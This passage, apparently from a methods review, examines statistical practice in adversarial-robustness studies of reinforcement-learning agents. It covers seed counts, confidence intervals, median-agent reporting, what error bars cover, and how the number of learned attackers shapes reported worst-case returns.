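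Attacks may well produce returns with two peaks even where ordinary returns have one. Some walkers trained by one method might stay upright under attack while others fall early, which would split their returns into two groups. The interquartile mean, the mean of the middle half of the results, is steadier because it leaves out the extremes, but this also hides rare failures.

### Intervals from two to twenty training seeds

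Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measured how the precision of a method's mean result depends on the number of training seeds. CRAX is a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent must earn reward while keeping unsafe behavior, such as contact with hazards, below a limit. A fast simulator let the researchers train eight methods on each of eight tasks with 20 seeds, for a total of 1,280 policies. They averaged 128 test episodes for each final policy, computed a 95% confidence interval for each method's mean using different numbers of seeds, and expressed half the interval's width as a percentage of the mean.

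This half-width averaged about 90% across the tasks at two seeds, 40% at three and 22% at five. On a task where a six-legged robot must walk with some of its feet off the ground, it was 382% at two seeds. At three seeds, the methods' confidence bands overlapped during most of training, and their order was unclear.

On two tasks, reaching for a target with a robot arm and pushing a block, the interval was narrower at three seeds than at 20 because the first three runs happened to agree and the next 17 differed from them. With three seeds, the standard deviation has a 22% chance of coming out much too small, as it did here.

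Tomilin and colleagues conclude that using more than five seeds adds little on most tasks, and they used ten for their main results. The formula for the interval predicts that it halves between three and five seeds, which is close to what they measured, and that it shrinks by more than 60% between five and 20. Whether that further reduction matters depends on the claim. An interval of 22% on either side is narrow enough to show that one method gets twice as much reward as another, but too wide to distinguish two methods that differ by 10%.

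On the hardest tasks, the interval's half-width was around 30% with ten seeds and still around 30% with 20. If the standard deviation had stayed the same, the ten extra seeds would have narrowed the interval by about a third. Tomilin and colleagues attribute the wide intervals to occasional runs that never learn a useful policy, and the later seeds probably included more of these.

CRAX has no attacker, so its percentages don't apply to robustness experiments, although the arithmetic of small samples does. An attack lowers the mean, which makes the same spread a larger percentage of it. The percentage is meaningless when the mean is near zero, and some attacks push the mean return below zero, as SA-RL did on HalfCheetah. Learned attackers add more variation, because one may fail to train against a particular policy. A good defence could instead reduce the spread, if it prevents the worst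 failures in every training run. Only a seed study with attackers could show which effect is larger.

### A worst-case gap from three seeds

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* contains a claim that these calculations can test. In this study, four agents share one policy and must reach their goals on a small grid without blocking each other. One method, Adv-PPO, trains the policy on perturbed observations. A second, Adv-PPO+MACER, trains a finished Adv-PPO policy for another 50,000 steps with an extra term that penalizes actions that change easily under noise.

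In the worst attack condition, Adv-PPO reached a success rate of 59.2%, and the three Adv-PPO+MACER policies reached 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%. The study concludes that the gap is "robust to the seed choice".

The three training seeds cover only the last 50,000 steps, because all three runs started from the same saved Adv-PPO policy, the strongest one available. Adv-PPO and the PPO baseline each have only one training seed. The comparison is therefore between three policies with a common origin and one other policy, and it doesn't measure how much Adv-PPO policies vary between training seeds. The set-up description refers readers to the limitations section for the implications, but that section discusses only the small grid and the strength of the attacks.

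Suppose Adv-PPO policies vary as much as the three fine-tuned ones, with a standard deviation of 6.0 points. The standard error of the difference between a mean of three policies and a single policy is then 6.0 × √(1/3 + 1), or about 7 points, so the gap of 18.3 points is 2.6 standard errors. Because the standard deviation is estimated from only three values, significance requires a gap of 4.3 standard errors, and this one is not significant (p is about 0.12). A permutation test of three policies against one has only four possible labellings, so its p-value cannot be below 0.25.

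Even this calculation is optimistic, because policies trained from scratch with different seeds probably vary more than three short continuations of the same policy. The episodes also add noise. Each success rate comes from 30 episodes with four agents, so 59.2% means that 71 of 120 agents reached their goals. If the agents succeeded or failed independently, the standard error of that figure would be 4.5 percentage points. The actual standard error is larger because agents that block each other fail together.

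The study also reports a 2.4-point gain in mean success under attack, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 4.9. The interval comes from resampling the 21 attack settings, so it shows that the gain is fairly consistent across attacks on these particular policies. A different set of training runs could have produced a different gain.

Some of the evidence is stronger. The PPO policy reached only 2.5% in its worst condition, and a gap of 75 points is too large for almost any plausible spread between trained policies to explain. All three continuations also beat the policy they started from, which is useful to anyone who has that policy. But the study has no control run that continues for 50,000 steps without the extra term, so additional training may explain part of the improvement.

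A better test would be to train six Adv-PPO policies from scratch, continue training each one both with and without the extra term, and analyse the six differences. If all six favoured the extra term, a paired permutation test would give p = 0.03.

### Five, twenty or fifty

Many experiments don't have even three training runs. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to security tasks such as detecting intrusions and testing websites, with two reviewers assessing each paper. Of these papers, 38 (57.6%) did not discuss repeated training runs, six discussed them partly, and 22 analysed the variation between runs. The review excludes research on attacks against reinforcement-learning agents, so the shares could differ for robustness experiments.

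McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five policies, and preferably 20 or 50 for stronger claims. The t-test has roughly 80% power to detect a gap of two standard deviations with five policies per method, 0.9 standard deviations with 20, and just under 0.6 with 50.

One of their own experiments shows that 20 runs can be too few. They used 20 runs to compare two versions of an agent that searches websites for vulnerabilities. The original version found 75.2% of the vulnerabilities, with a confidence interval from 59.4% to 90.9%. A version with more informative observations found 85.3%, with an interval from 76.7% to 94.0%. They call the improvement significant, but the difference is only about 1.2 standard errors. Judging by the intervals, the effect size is about 0.37, and detecting an effect that small reliably would take more than 100 runs per version.

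The spread can differ greatly between methods on the same task. Henderson and colleagues give bootstrap intervals for several algorithms on the walker, without an attack. TRPO had a mean of 3,072 and an interval of 2,957 to 3,183, while DDPG had a mean of 1,582 and an interval of 901 to 2,174. The DDPG interval is more than five times as wide, so DDPG would need about 30 times as many policies for the same precision. Intervals from so few runs are rough, but the difference is large enough that DDPG would probably still need many more policies than TRPO.

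No single number of trained policies suits every experiment. Henderson and colleagues suggest power analysis instead of recommending a number. Patterson and colleagues say that five runs are almost never enough for strong claims, and that even 30 can be too few if the results are heavily skewed. An experiment that tests many conditions at once needs even more runs, because each condition requires a stricter significance threshold.

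A researcher can choose the number of policies per method by deciding on the smallest gap that would matter in practice, assuming a pessimistic standard deviation, and calculating the number from the two. If training that many policies is impractical, the same calculation gives the smallest gap the experiment can reliably detect. With three policies per method, that gap is about three standard deviations. For walkers with a standard deviation of 1,000, it is roughly 3,100 points, which is probably larger than most differences between defences in the walker literature.

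### Language-model agents that share a checkpoint

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents. They usually start from a model that can already do the task to some extent, so results may vary much less between training runs. *MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training a 35-billion-parameter model to carry out machine-learning projects using diagnostic tools. One rewards only the final outcome, while SPICE, the paper's own method, also scores each tool use. Each method had three training seeds.

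On 25 test tasks similar to the training tasks, outcome-only training gave success rates of 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%, and SPICE gave 69.2%, 68.0% and 68.8%. The standard deviations were 1.0 point for outcome-only training and 0.6 points for SPICE. On ten less familiar tasks, both standard deviations were 1.0 point, and SPICE led by 5 points on average.

The lead of 20.8 points on the familiar tasks is about 30 standard errors, so three seeds per method are plenty for this comparison. A permutation test would still give p = 0.10, but only because so few labellings are possible with three seeds per method.

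The standard deviations are surprisingly small. Each success rate comes from 250 test runs, and if the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.9 points at a success rate of 69%. But each policy attempts the same 25 tasks ten times with the same evaluation seeds, so the scatter is smaller if the policies solve most tasks either nearly always or nearly never. Three values also give only a rough estimate of any standard deviation.

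All the runs started from the same checkpoint, a copy of the model saved after an earlier stage of training on demonstrations. Yu and colleagues point out that their three seeds therefore measure only the variability of the reinforcement-learning stage. SPICE might gain more or less when started from a checkpoint produced by another run of the earlier stage.

Nobody attacked these models either, and models with similar average scores can still perform differently under the strongest attack. The three path-finding policies also shared a checkpoint, and their mean success rates under attack were similar, but their results in the worst condition were not.

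## What means, medians and error bars show

Most robustness papers summarize the scores of all the policies trained by one method with a single number, such as a mean or median, and a plus-or-minus figure. The choice of statistic can determine which method ranks first, and the plus-or-minus figure often does not measure how much the policies differ.

### Ten policies, four summaries

Suppose a researcher trains ten walkers with method A, and their mean returns under attack are

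150, 200, 250, 2,800, 2,900, 2,950, 3,000, 3,050, 3,100 and 3,200.

In this invented example, seven walkers keep going and three fall almost at once. Ten walkers trained with a rival method, B, all score between 2,300 and 2,500, with a mean and median of 2,400.

Method A's policies fall into two groups with a gap of 2,550 points between them, and the best policy scored 3,200. The mean is 2,160, although no policy scored near that, and the standard deviation is 1,357. Reporting "2,160 ± 1,357" therefore misleadingly suggests a broad spread of scores around 2,160 that reaches up to 3,517.

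The median is the middle value, or the point halfway between the two middle values if the number of policies is even. Here it is 2,925, which describes the successful policies well. It would still be 2,925 if the three failed policies had scored 2,700.

The median agent is the policy in the middle when a researcher ranks all the trained policies by robustness. Its natural return and its return under each attack all come from the same network, which is an advantage over taking a separate median for each return. With ten policies there are two candidates for the middle, at 2,900 and 2,950, which is a reason to train an odd number.

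The interquartile mean (IQM) is the average of the results left after dropping the lowest and highest quarters. With ten policies, that means dropping two and a half from each end, so the 250 and the 3,050 get half weight, the four values between them get full weight, and the IQM is 2,660. A program that drops only whole policies would get 2,492 by dropping two from each end, or 2,913 by dropping three. With so few policies, the choice of rounding rule can change the result by more than 400 points.

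| Summary | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2,160 | 2,400 |
| Median | 2,925 | 2,400 |
| Interquartile mean | 2,660 | about 2,400 |
| Median agent | 2,900 or 2,950 | about 2,400 |
| Worst policy | 150 | 2,300 |
| Policies above 1,000 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Method B does better on the mean, and method A does better on the other three averages. Which average matters depends on how an engineer will choose a policy to deploy. An engineer who will train one policy and deploy it without an attack test should prefer B, while one who can train ten, attack them all and keep the best should prefer A.

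### One hundred runs on Atari

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommended the IQM after a large experiment without attackers. The experiment used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games in which an agent gets only 100,000 steps of practice on each game, or two to three hours of play. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs per algorithm, and a few had used ten or 20. Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five algorithms 100 times on every game. They scored each trained policy over 100 episodes and rescaled the scores so that random play earned 0 and an average human earned 1.

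Researchers using this benchmark usually averaged the runs within each game and reported the median of the 26 averages. For each algorithm, Agarwal and colleagues drew 100,000 random sets of runs, each the same size as in the original publication (five, ten or 20 runs), and calculated this median for each set. Several published medians were much higher or lower than the average of the resampled medians. The published results may even have ranked two of the algorithms, DER and OTR, in the wrong order.

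Besides chance, the evaluation procedure was also a cause. The published result for another algorithm, CURL, came from a procedure that took a maximum over several evaluations, which favours lucky measurements. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way, its result was far above the published one for CURL, although DER appeared to be the better algorithm all along.

But even with 50 runs, chance alone left the medians quite uncertain, and Agarwal and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 runs were needed. In another test, they compared an algorithm called SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Using the median, detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. When they left the scores unchanged, two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20%.

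The median was also biased in small samples. For SPR, the expected median from five runs differed from the one from 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead over a competing algorithm.

The figure of 50 to 100 runs is for medians over 26 games, so it does not apply to a median of policies on a single task. Both kinds of median are uncertain because they depend on the exact values of only the one or two middle results, while the IQM averages the middle half. Agarwal and colleagues pool the scores from all runs and games before trimming, so five runs on 26 games give 130 scores, and the IQM averages about 65 of them.

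When results follow a bell curve and samples are large, the standard error of the median is 25% larger than that of the mean, and the IQM's is 9% larger. Matching the mean's precision therefore requires 57% more policies for the median and 20% more for the IQM. If a few extreme scores inflate the variance, the IQM can be more precise than the mean. In the Atari data, the IQM's confidence intervals were much narrower than the median's.

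### When the lowest quarter is the interesting part

The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. On a benchmark of many games, this stops one extreme score from dominating the average. In a robustness experiment, however, the lowest quarter may consist of the policies that the attacker defeated, which the experiment is meant to find. If a defence fails in 20% of training runs, its IQM over many policies will be almost the same as that of a defence that never fails.

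Leaving out some low scores can be reasonable. A walker that never learned to walk will also have a low return under attack, and that return contains no information about the defence. But a researcher can identify such policies from their natural returns and count them separately, whereas the IQM removes low scores whatever their cause.

The IQM also becomes unsteady once more than a quarter of the policies fail. Suppose every training run has a 30% chance of failing, failed policies score 200 and the others score 3,000. With ten policies, each additional failure lowers the mean by 280 points. The IQM drops the lowest two and a half results and averages the middle five, so each failure beyond the first two and a half lowers it by 560 points. Across many repeats of the whole experiment, the standard error would be about 410 for the mean, 580 for the IQM and 700 for the median. The IQM's standard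 error is over 40% larger than the mean's, compared with 9% larger when scores follow a bell curve.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend tools that keep the failures visible. A performance profile is a curve that gives, for every score τ, the share of runs above it. For P policies on one task, this is

F(τ) = (number of policies that score above τ) / P

Method A's curve is at 70% for scores of both 1,000 and 2,500, while method B's falls from 100% at 1,000 to zero at 2,500. The curves cross, so neither method is better at every threshold. A single odd run can move a curve by at most 1/P at any point.

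The optimality gap is how far runs fall short of a chosen target on average. With a target of 2,000, method A's three failures fall short by 1,850, 1,800 and 1,750, so its gap is 540 when averaged over all its runs, while method B's is zero. The measure suits robustness studies with a minimum acceptable return, as long as the researcher sets the target before seeing the results.

Another of their measures, the probability of improvement, is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of the other. If method A beats method B 70% of the time, the measure ignores how badly A does in the other 30%. It can still show that a claim of a small improvement is doubtful. On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that one algorithm had only a 40–50% chance of beating the algorithm it was supposed to improve on.

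### A defence that worked on three policies out of five

Outcomes split like this in real experiments. *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) studied attacks on actions instead of observations. A simulated robot has to drive to a goal, and a learned attacker alters its motor commands to steer it somewhere else. Lee and colleagues selected five policies that such attackers could steer and trained each one further under attack.

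On average, the extra training seemed to roughly halve the attacker's success. When the two goals were at least 0.5 units apart, the robots reached the attacker's goal 10.8 times per episode before the training and 6.0 times after it. They reached their own goal 1.0 times before and 5.7 times after. But these averages cover five policies, of which three had become robust and two had not. When Lee and colleagues trained new attackers against all five, the attackers had trouble with the three robust policies but could still steer the other two.

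The published averages fit such a split closely. If the two vulnerable policies still reached the attacker's goal 10.8 times per episode, the other three must have averaged about 2.9. The difference between the two groups alone produces a standard deviation of 3.9. Combining that with the standard deviation of 3.0 from before the extra training gives 4.9, which matches the 4.89 in the table. A reader might wonder why the spread grew from 3.0 to 4.9, but could not tell from these numbers that the defence had failed completely on two policies.

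Looking at individual policies also suggested a cause. Across 20 policies for one of the driving tasks, those that often sent commands at the limits of the permitted range were harder to steer. The three policies that became robust sent many more such commands after the extra training, which an average over all five could not have shown. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that success depends heavily on the seed, and suspect the attacks were too strong for the other two policies to learn from.

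The defence succeeded for three of the five policies, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. The median agent would have been robust, so a paper that showed only this agent would have presented the defence as a success. If the true failure rate is 40%, repeating the experiment with five new policies would have a 32% chance of producing a vulnerable median agent and the opposite conclusion.

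Some of the apparent robustness could also be due to attackers failing to learn. On the harder of the two driving tasks, only two of the first five attackers of this kind achieved high rewards.

### How the median agent became a convention

Reporting changed between the paper that introduced SA-PPO and the one that introduced ATLA-PPO. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues drew box plots of the returns of all their PPO and SA-PPO policies. The plots show the median, the quartiles, and the lowest and highest returns, so readers can see how poorly the worst policy performed. For DDPG, they trained 11 policies per method, but their table includes only the policy with the median return under the strongest attack.

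In 2021, Zhang and colleagues reported only the median agent from each set of 21 in their tables, because a median run is easier to reproduce than the best one. This is much better than reporting the best agent, but the ten agents below the median could all have failed without changing any number in the tables.

Zhang and colleagues also ranked the agents before running the strongest attack, SA-RL. They attacked all 21 agents with random noise, the maximal action difference attack, Robust Sarsa and a gradient attack based on value estimates, then ranked the agents by their lowest return under these four attacks and selected the middle one. They ran SA-RL only on this agent, training 100 to 200 attackers. Running it on all 21 would have required training thousands more, but an agent in the middle of the first ranking could be near the top or bottom under SA-RL. The worst-case returns in the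 tables, many of which come from SA-RL, are therefore not necessarily the median worst-case returns across the 21 agents.

To choose the strength of SA-PPO's penalty, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents at each setting and kept the setting whose median agent had the highest worst-case return. Picking the best of several medians probably makes the reported return a little too high.

### What the plus-or-minus figure covers

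The 2021 tables give SA-PPO's worst-case return on the walker as 2,908 ± 1,136. According to the caption, 1,136 is the standard deviation over 50 episodes. All 50 come from the median agent, facing the attacker that lowered its return the most. Readers who know that there were 21 policies could easily mistake this figure for the standard deviation between them. Dividing it by √50 gives 161, the standard error of that agent's mean return against that attacker.

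The figures for Hopper, a one-legged robot, show this difference. SA-PPO's return without an attack is 3,705 ± 2, and 21 separate training runs are unlikely to agree to within two points. The undefended PPO agent scored 636 ± 9 under the SA-RL attack. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, later trained 17 undefended PPO policies on Hopper and used the same type of attack with the same perturbation budget. Their median result was 79 ± 2. The 557-point gap comes from the policies, the attackers or both, and neither plus-or-minus figure reflects the possibility of a gap that large.

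A power calculation needs the standard deviation between policies, which these tables do not contain. Using the standard deviation between episodes instead gives a meaningless answer. For example, a version of ATLA-PPO with a memory network had a worst-case score of 3,219 ± 1,132 on the walker, 311 points more than SA-PPO. With 1,134 as the standard deviation, the rule of 15.7/d² gives about 210 policies per method. If the standard deviation between policies were 500 points, about 40 would be enough, and if it were 2,000, about 650 would be needed.

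Recent papers have kept the convention. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) presents "median seed models", each tested for 20 episodes, and its plus-or-minus figures again describe variation across episodes. Its learning curves shade the standard deviation across training seeds, but only for returns without an attack, so readers cannot see how much robustness varies between seeds.

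The table below adds two examples from 2026 that earlier sections described in detail. These papers are too few to show how common each practice is.

| Study | Policies per method | Result shown | What the error bar covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020, PPO | at least 15 | box plot | all policies (quartiles and extremes) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020, DDPG | 11 | median agent | episodes of that agent |
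| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | 21 | median agent | 50 episodes |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | 17 | median | 50 episodes |
| Nakanishi and colleagues, 2025 | no number in the results table | median agent | 20 episodes |
| Path-finding study, 2026 | 3 continuations of one policy | each policy's score, and the mean | 21 attack settings |
| *RoAd-RL*, 2026 | apparently 1 | that policy's score | no error bar |

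Only the box plots show the spread between policies directly. The path-finding study has far fewer training runs than the 2021 paper, but it lists each run's score, so readers can calculate the spread themselves.

Episode figures are still enough to reject some claims. Li and colleagues report that their method, BAR-PPO, which trains against deliberately weakened attackers, improves the worst-case return on Hopper by 4% over the next best method (1,340 ± 42 against 1,286 ± 282). The 54-point lead is only 1.3 standard errors, so it could be episode noise even if the claim were only about these two policies. On the walker, Nakanishi and colleagues' best new method scored 4,981 ± 1,567 in the worst case, while the simpler Robust-SAC scored 5,180 ± 808. That difference is half a standard error, so the two policies are effectively tied.

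BAR-PPO's lead is far larger on the walker, scoring 2,699 points against 1,064. The gap between the two policies in the table is more than seven standard errors. Whether the gap between the methods is significant depends on how much scores vary between policies trained with the same method, which is unpublished. If scores follow a bell curve, the difference between two medians of 17 policies has a standard error of about 0.43 times the standard deviation between policies, so the lead would be significant unless that standard deviation exceeded roughly 1,900 points. BAR-PPO is probably the better method on this task, and the 17 scores for each method would be enough to check.

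### What to publish

A robustness paper is most useful when it reports every policy's score under every attack, along with its natural return. A list of 21 scores fits on one line and lets readers calculate any summary they prefer, count the failures and plan a follow-up experiment. Agarwal and colleagues released all their individual runs for this reason. Zhang and colleagues had already run four attacks on all 21 agents to rank them, so listing those scores would have taken no extra computation.

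The paper also needs a confidence interval that accounts for the variation between policies. For method A in the invented example, the 95% interval for the mean is 2,160 ± 971. Because the scores form two groups, an interval for the failure rate is more informative. Method A's three failures in ten give an interval of 7% to 65%. Method B had no failures in ten, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

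Agarwal and colleagues recommend bootstrap intervals, resampling the runs separately for each task. In their tests, these intervals were about right with ten or more runs per task, but ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores. Ten runs on a single robot give only ten scores, fewer than Colas and colleagues recommend for the bootstrap.

A comparison of two methods needs an interval for the difference between them. Checking whether their separate intervals overlap, as readers often do, is too strict a test. If both means have the same standard error, their 95% intervals overlap until the means are 3.92 standard errors apart, but the difference is already significant at 2.77.

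In the invented example, method B's mean is 240 points higher than method A's, and the interval for the difference runs from about −730 to 1,210. Ten policies per method therefore don't establish which method has the higher mean. They also don't establish that method A fails more often, because three failures distributed at random among the 20 policies would all fall in the same method 21% of the time.

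## How many attackers a worst-case score needs

A policy's worst-case return comes from a search over attackers, so it depends on the search as well as the policy.

### Why the minimum falls as the search grows

Suppose a researcher trains many attackers against one policy, and the policy's mean returns under them follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 500. The expected lowest mean return is 2,000 with one attacker, about 980 with 30, 630 with 200 and 380 with 1,000, although the policy is the same each time.

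The minimum stays above a value t only if no attacker pushes the return below t. If F(t) is the share of attackers that can do so, the chance that n independent attackers all fail is

P(minimum > t) = (1 − F(t))ⁿ

In the example, 2.3% of attackers push the return below 1,000. A search with 30 attackers misses all of them about half the time, while a search with 200 misses all of them only about 1% of the time.

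Beyond 100 attackers, each doubling lowers the expected minimum by roughly another 100 points. In real environments, this decline must stop at the lowest possible return. In the video game RoadRunner, Sun and colleagues used PA-AD to cut an undefended policy's score from 46,278 to zero, the lowest possible score, so more attackers could not have lowered it further. One successful attacker proves that a policy is fragile, but a high minimum is weak evidence of robustness unless the search for attackers was thorough.

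Two defences are therefore comparable only if researchers search equally hard for attackers against both. If two equally robust policies face 30 and 200 attackers, the one that faced 30 will look about 350 points better on average. Chance still affects the comparison when the searches are equal, because the minimum score has a standard deviation of about 250 points with 30 attackers and 175 with 1,000.

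A researcher can check whether a search was long enough without training any more attackers. Sort the returns under N finished attackers from lowest to highest, R₁ to R_N. The expected minimum over a random n of them is

Σ Rᵢ × C(N − i, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For four attackers with returns of 500, 1,500, 1,800 and 2,000, this gives 1,450 for n = 1, 1,050 for n = 2, 750 for n = 3 and 500 for n = 4. If the curve is still falling steeply at n = N, more attackers would probably lower the score further. The same curve allows a fair comparison when one defence faced more attackers than another, since both can be read at the same n.

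With the same number of attackers, one attack method can still test a policy harder than another. On the walker, Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings each for SA-RL and PA-AD. Under most of the SA-RL attackers, the policy earned a return of 4,000 to 4,500, about the same as without an attack, and only one attacker pushed it below 2,000. A random sample of 100 SA-RL settings would have had a 46% chance of including that one. About 10% of the PA-AD settings cut the return to between 500 and 1,000, so a random sample of 30 would have had over a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For this policy, 30 PA-AD attackers are therefore a harder test than 100 SA-RL attackers.

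### Too little search and too few episodes

Too little search for strong attackers makes a policy look more robust than it is. Running too few episodes per attacker can have the opposite effect, because the lowest of many noisy measurements is usually low partly by chance.

Suppose each of 200 attackers leaves the policy with a true mean return of 2,000, and returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 1,000. With 50 episodes per attacker, each measured mean has a standard error of 141. The lowest of the 200 measured means will be about 1,610 on average, nearly 400 points too low. With 1,000 episodes per attacker, the lowest would average about 1,910.

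The remedy is to run the chosen attacker again on new evaluation seeds and report only the new result. The new episodes were not used to choose the attacker, so their mean score is an unbiased estimate of the policy's expected score against it.

The mean from fresh episodes still slightly overestimates the true minimum, because noise sometimes gives a slightly weaker attacker the lowest measured score. If the attackers differ in strength as in the first example, with a standard deviation of 500, the true minimum over 200 attackers is about 630. The lowest measured mean is about 570, and fresh episodes for the same attacker give about 680. Rerunning the ten lowest-scoring attackers for many episodes before choosing one would close most of the gap between 680 and 630.

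In 2021, Zhang and colleagues reported the lowest score among all the attackers they trained, and they mention no second test of the strongest one. For SA-PPO on the walker, that attacker's score had a standard error of 161. If many of the 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers were about equally strong, the published score of 2,908 could be about 400 points too low as an estimate of the worst case among these attackers. It was still far too high as an estimate of the true worst case, since PA-AD later reduced the return to 1,042.

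The risk is greater with fewer episodes. Nakanishi and colleagues trained about 70 attackers per agent, evaluated each over 20 episodes and kept the worst score. With the example's standard deviation of 1,000, each attacker's mean score would have a standard error of 224. If they used the same 20 episodes to choose the attacker and to report its score, and all 70 attackers were equally strong, the reported score would be about 530 points too low.

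### From one attacker to thousands

The number of learned attackers per policy has ranged from one to more than 100 across studies. *UACER* (2025) trains agents alongside an adversary, then tests the finished policy against a single adversary trained against it. Zhang and colleagues used 30 settings of Robust Sarsa in 2020, and in 2021 they added 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers to the same 30. Sun and colleagues reported the strongest of 50 PA-AD attackers.

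The last column of this table applies the invented bell curve to each number. It shows how much the size of the search alone could matter, but does not estimate any study's error.

| Study | Learned attackers per policy | Expected minimum in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *UACER* | 1 | 2,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | 30 | 980 |
| Sun and colleagues | 50 (PA-AD only) | 875 |
| Nakanishi and colleagues | about 70 | 810 |
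| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | 130 to 230 | 600 to 700 |
| Andam and colleagues | 776 or 2,328 | 415 or 260 |

Adding the SA-RL attack reversed a ranking in the 2021 paper that introduced it. On Hopper, the lowest return under the five older attacks was 1,130 for SA-PPO and 1,679 for ATLA-PPO with a plain network. SA-RL lowered these to 1,076 and 976, which put SA-PPO above ATLA-PPO. Zhang and colleagues write that this version of ATLA-PPO outperforms SA-PPO on Hopper and the walker, but in their table it has the lower worst-case return on both.

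PA-AD then sharply lowered the returns of several policies that had held up against the earlier attacks. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it reduced SA-PPO's worst-case return from 2,511 to −1,296. It reduced that of the strongest version of ATLA-PPO, which has a memory network and SA-PPO's penalty, from 3,765 to 220.

The largest drop was in RoadRunner, where Sun and colleagues attacked a DQN policy trained with RADIAL, a defence that minimizes an upper limit on the training loss under attack. PA-AD cut the policy's score from 39,102 without an attack to 1,366 at a budget of 3/255 (each pixel can change by up to three brightness levels out of 255). Sun and colleagues write that the policy had scored more than 10,000 under other attacks, as RADIAL's developers had reported. In Sun and colleagues' own tests, its scores under five other attacks ranged from 9,808 to 39,866.

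Other policies in the same experiments held up. A RADIAL policy trained with A3C, another learning algorithm, scored 30,854 in RoadRunner without an attack and 29,768 under PA-AD at the same budget. Nobody could have predicted from the older attacks alone how differently these two policies would fare under PA-AD.

Sun and colleagues' defence, PA-ATLA, may have been tested with a less thorough search for attackers than its rivals were. Their SA-RL scores for SA-PPO and ATLA-PPO are identical to those in the 2021 paper, which came from 100 to 200 attackers. They say they ran SA-RL with the settings that were best for ordinary PPO training, which suggests a much smaller search against PA-ATLA. Only one of 216 SA-RL settings worked well on the undefended walker, so settings chosen for ordinary PPO training could easily have missed a weakness in PA-ATLA.

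Nakanishi and colleagues avoided this problem by training the same number of attackers against every method. Zhang and colleagues instead adapted the search to each defence. For ATLA-PPO, they tried learning rates from 0.3 to 3 times those of the attacker used in training. For other policies, they tried the same range relative to the agent's own learning rates. Adapting the search may produce stronger attackers, but it makes it harder to define equal effort across defences.

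### The 2,328 attackers of Andam and colleagues

The largest search so far is Andam and colleagues' evaluation of six defences on three simulated robots. They trained three types of attacker on a fixed grid of settings, such as learning rates and network options. SA-RL and PA-AD attackers each trained for two million steps, the same number as the policies they attacked, and most Robust Sarsa attackers trained for one million.

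| Attack | Combinations of settings | Attackers, counting 3 seeds | Strongest attack (out of 18 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | 144 | 432 | 10 |
| SA-RL | 200 | 600 | 7 |
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 | 1 |

The last column shows how often each type of attack produced the lowest return for a defence on a robot. PA-AD accounts for more than half of the attackers but produced the lowest return only once, against Advis on HalfCheetah, and by less than eight points. Without those 1,296 attackers, 17 of the 18 worst-case scores would have been the same. Robust Sarsa, the oldest of the three, produced the lowest return most often. Nobody could have known this in advance, and Sun and colleagues had found PA-AD to be the strongest attack in most of their tests. Andam and colleagues' software also uses a different formula to compute PA-AD's perturbations, which may have weakened it. Still, using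 several types of attack did more to lower the worst-case scores here than searching longer with one type.

It is unclear whether the three seeds are attacker seeds or defence training seeds. The main text describes 1,296 PA-AD attackers per agent as 432 configurations times three seeds, which suggests attacker seeds. But each defence also had three training seeds, and 776 attackers against each of the three policies would give the same total of 2,328. Andam and colleagues list the grids in their appendix without specifying which kind of seed they used.

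Judging by the reported computing time, it is more plausible that each defence faced 2,328 attackers in total than that each of its three policies did. The time works out at about 36 minutes per attacker in the first case but only 12 minutes in the second, and Sun and colleagues needed nearly an hour and a half to train a PA-AD attacker for the same number of steps, although on different hardware. A total of 2,328 could mean that one policy faced all the attackers or that three policies faced 776 each.

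If three policies faced 776 attackers each and the published minimum is taken over all three policies, it describes the least robust of three training runs. If one policy faced all the attackers, the minimum contains no information about the other two.

Each attacker's score is also an interquartile mean over 1,000 episodes, so it leaves out the worst and best quarters of episodes. For WocaR-RL on the walker, the worst-case score is 185, but the standard deviation is 1,907. A spread that wide around a score that low means a minority of episodes went well. If failed episodes earned 185 and successful ones earned the natural return of about 6,400, roughly one episode in ten succeeded, and the ordinary mean would be about 840.

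### Strong attackers for one defence are weak against another

Andam and colleagues also tested whether researchers can find a few strong attackers and reuse their settings against other defences. They attacked six defences with the same 432 PA-AD configurations and listed the strongest 5% against each, about 22 configurations. They compared the lists in pairs using Jaccard similarity, the number of configurations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 22 share 11 configurations, the similarity is 11/33, or 0.33. Two random lists would share about one configuration, for a similarity of 0.03.

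The overlap was low across the six defences. A researcher who tunes the attack on one defence and reuses the same few settings on another will probably test the second less severely.

This comparison lacks a control for luck in attacker training. The strongest 5% might also change if researchers repeated the whole search against the same policy with new attacker seeds. The overlap between two such repeats would show how much of the disagreement comes from the defences. Either explanation supports running a broad search against every policy.

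### The mean, the minimum and CVaR

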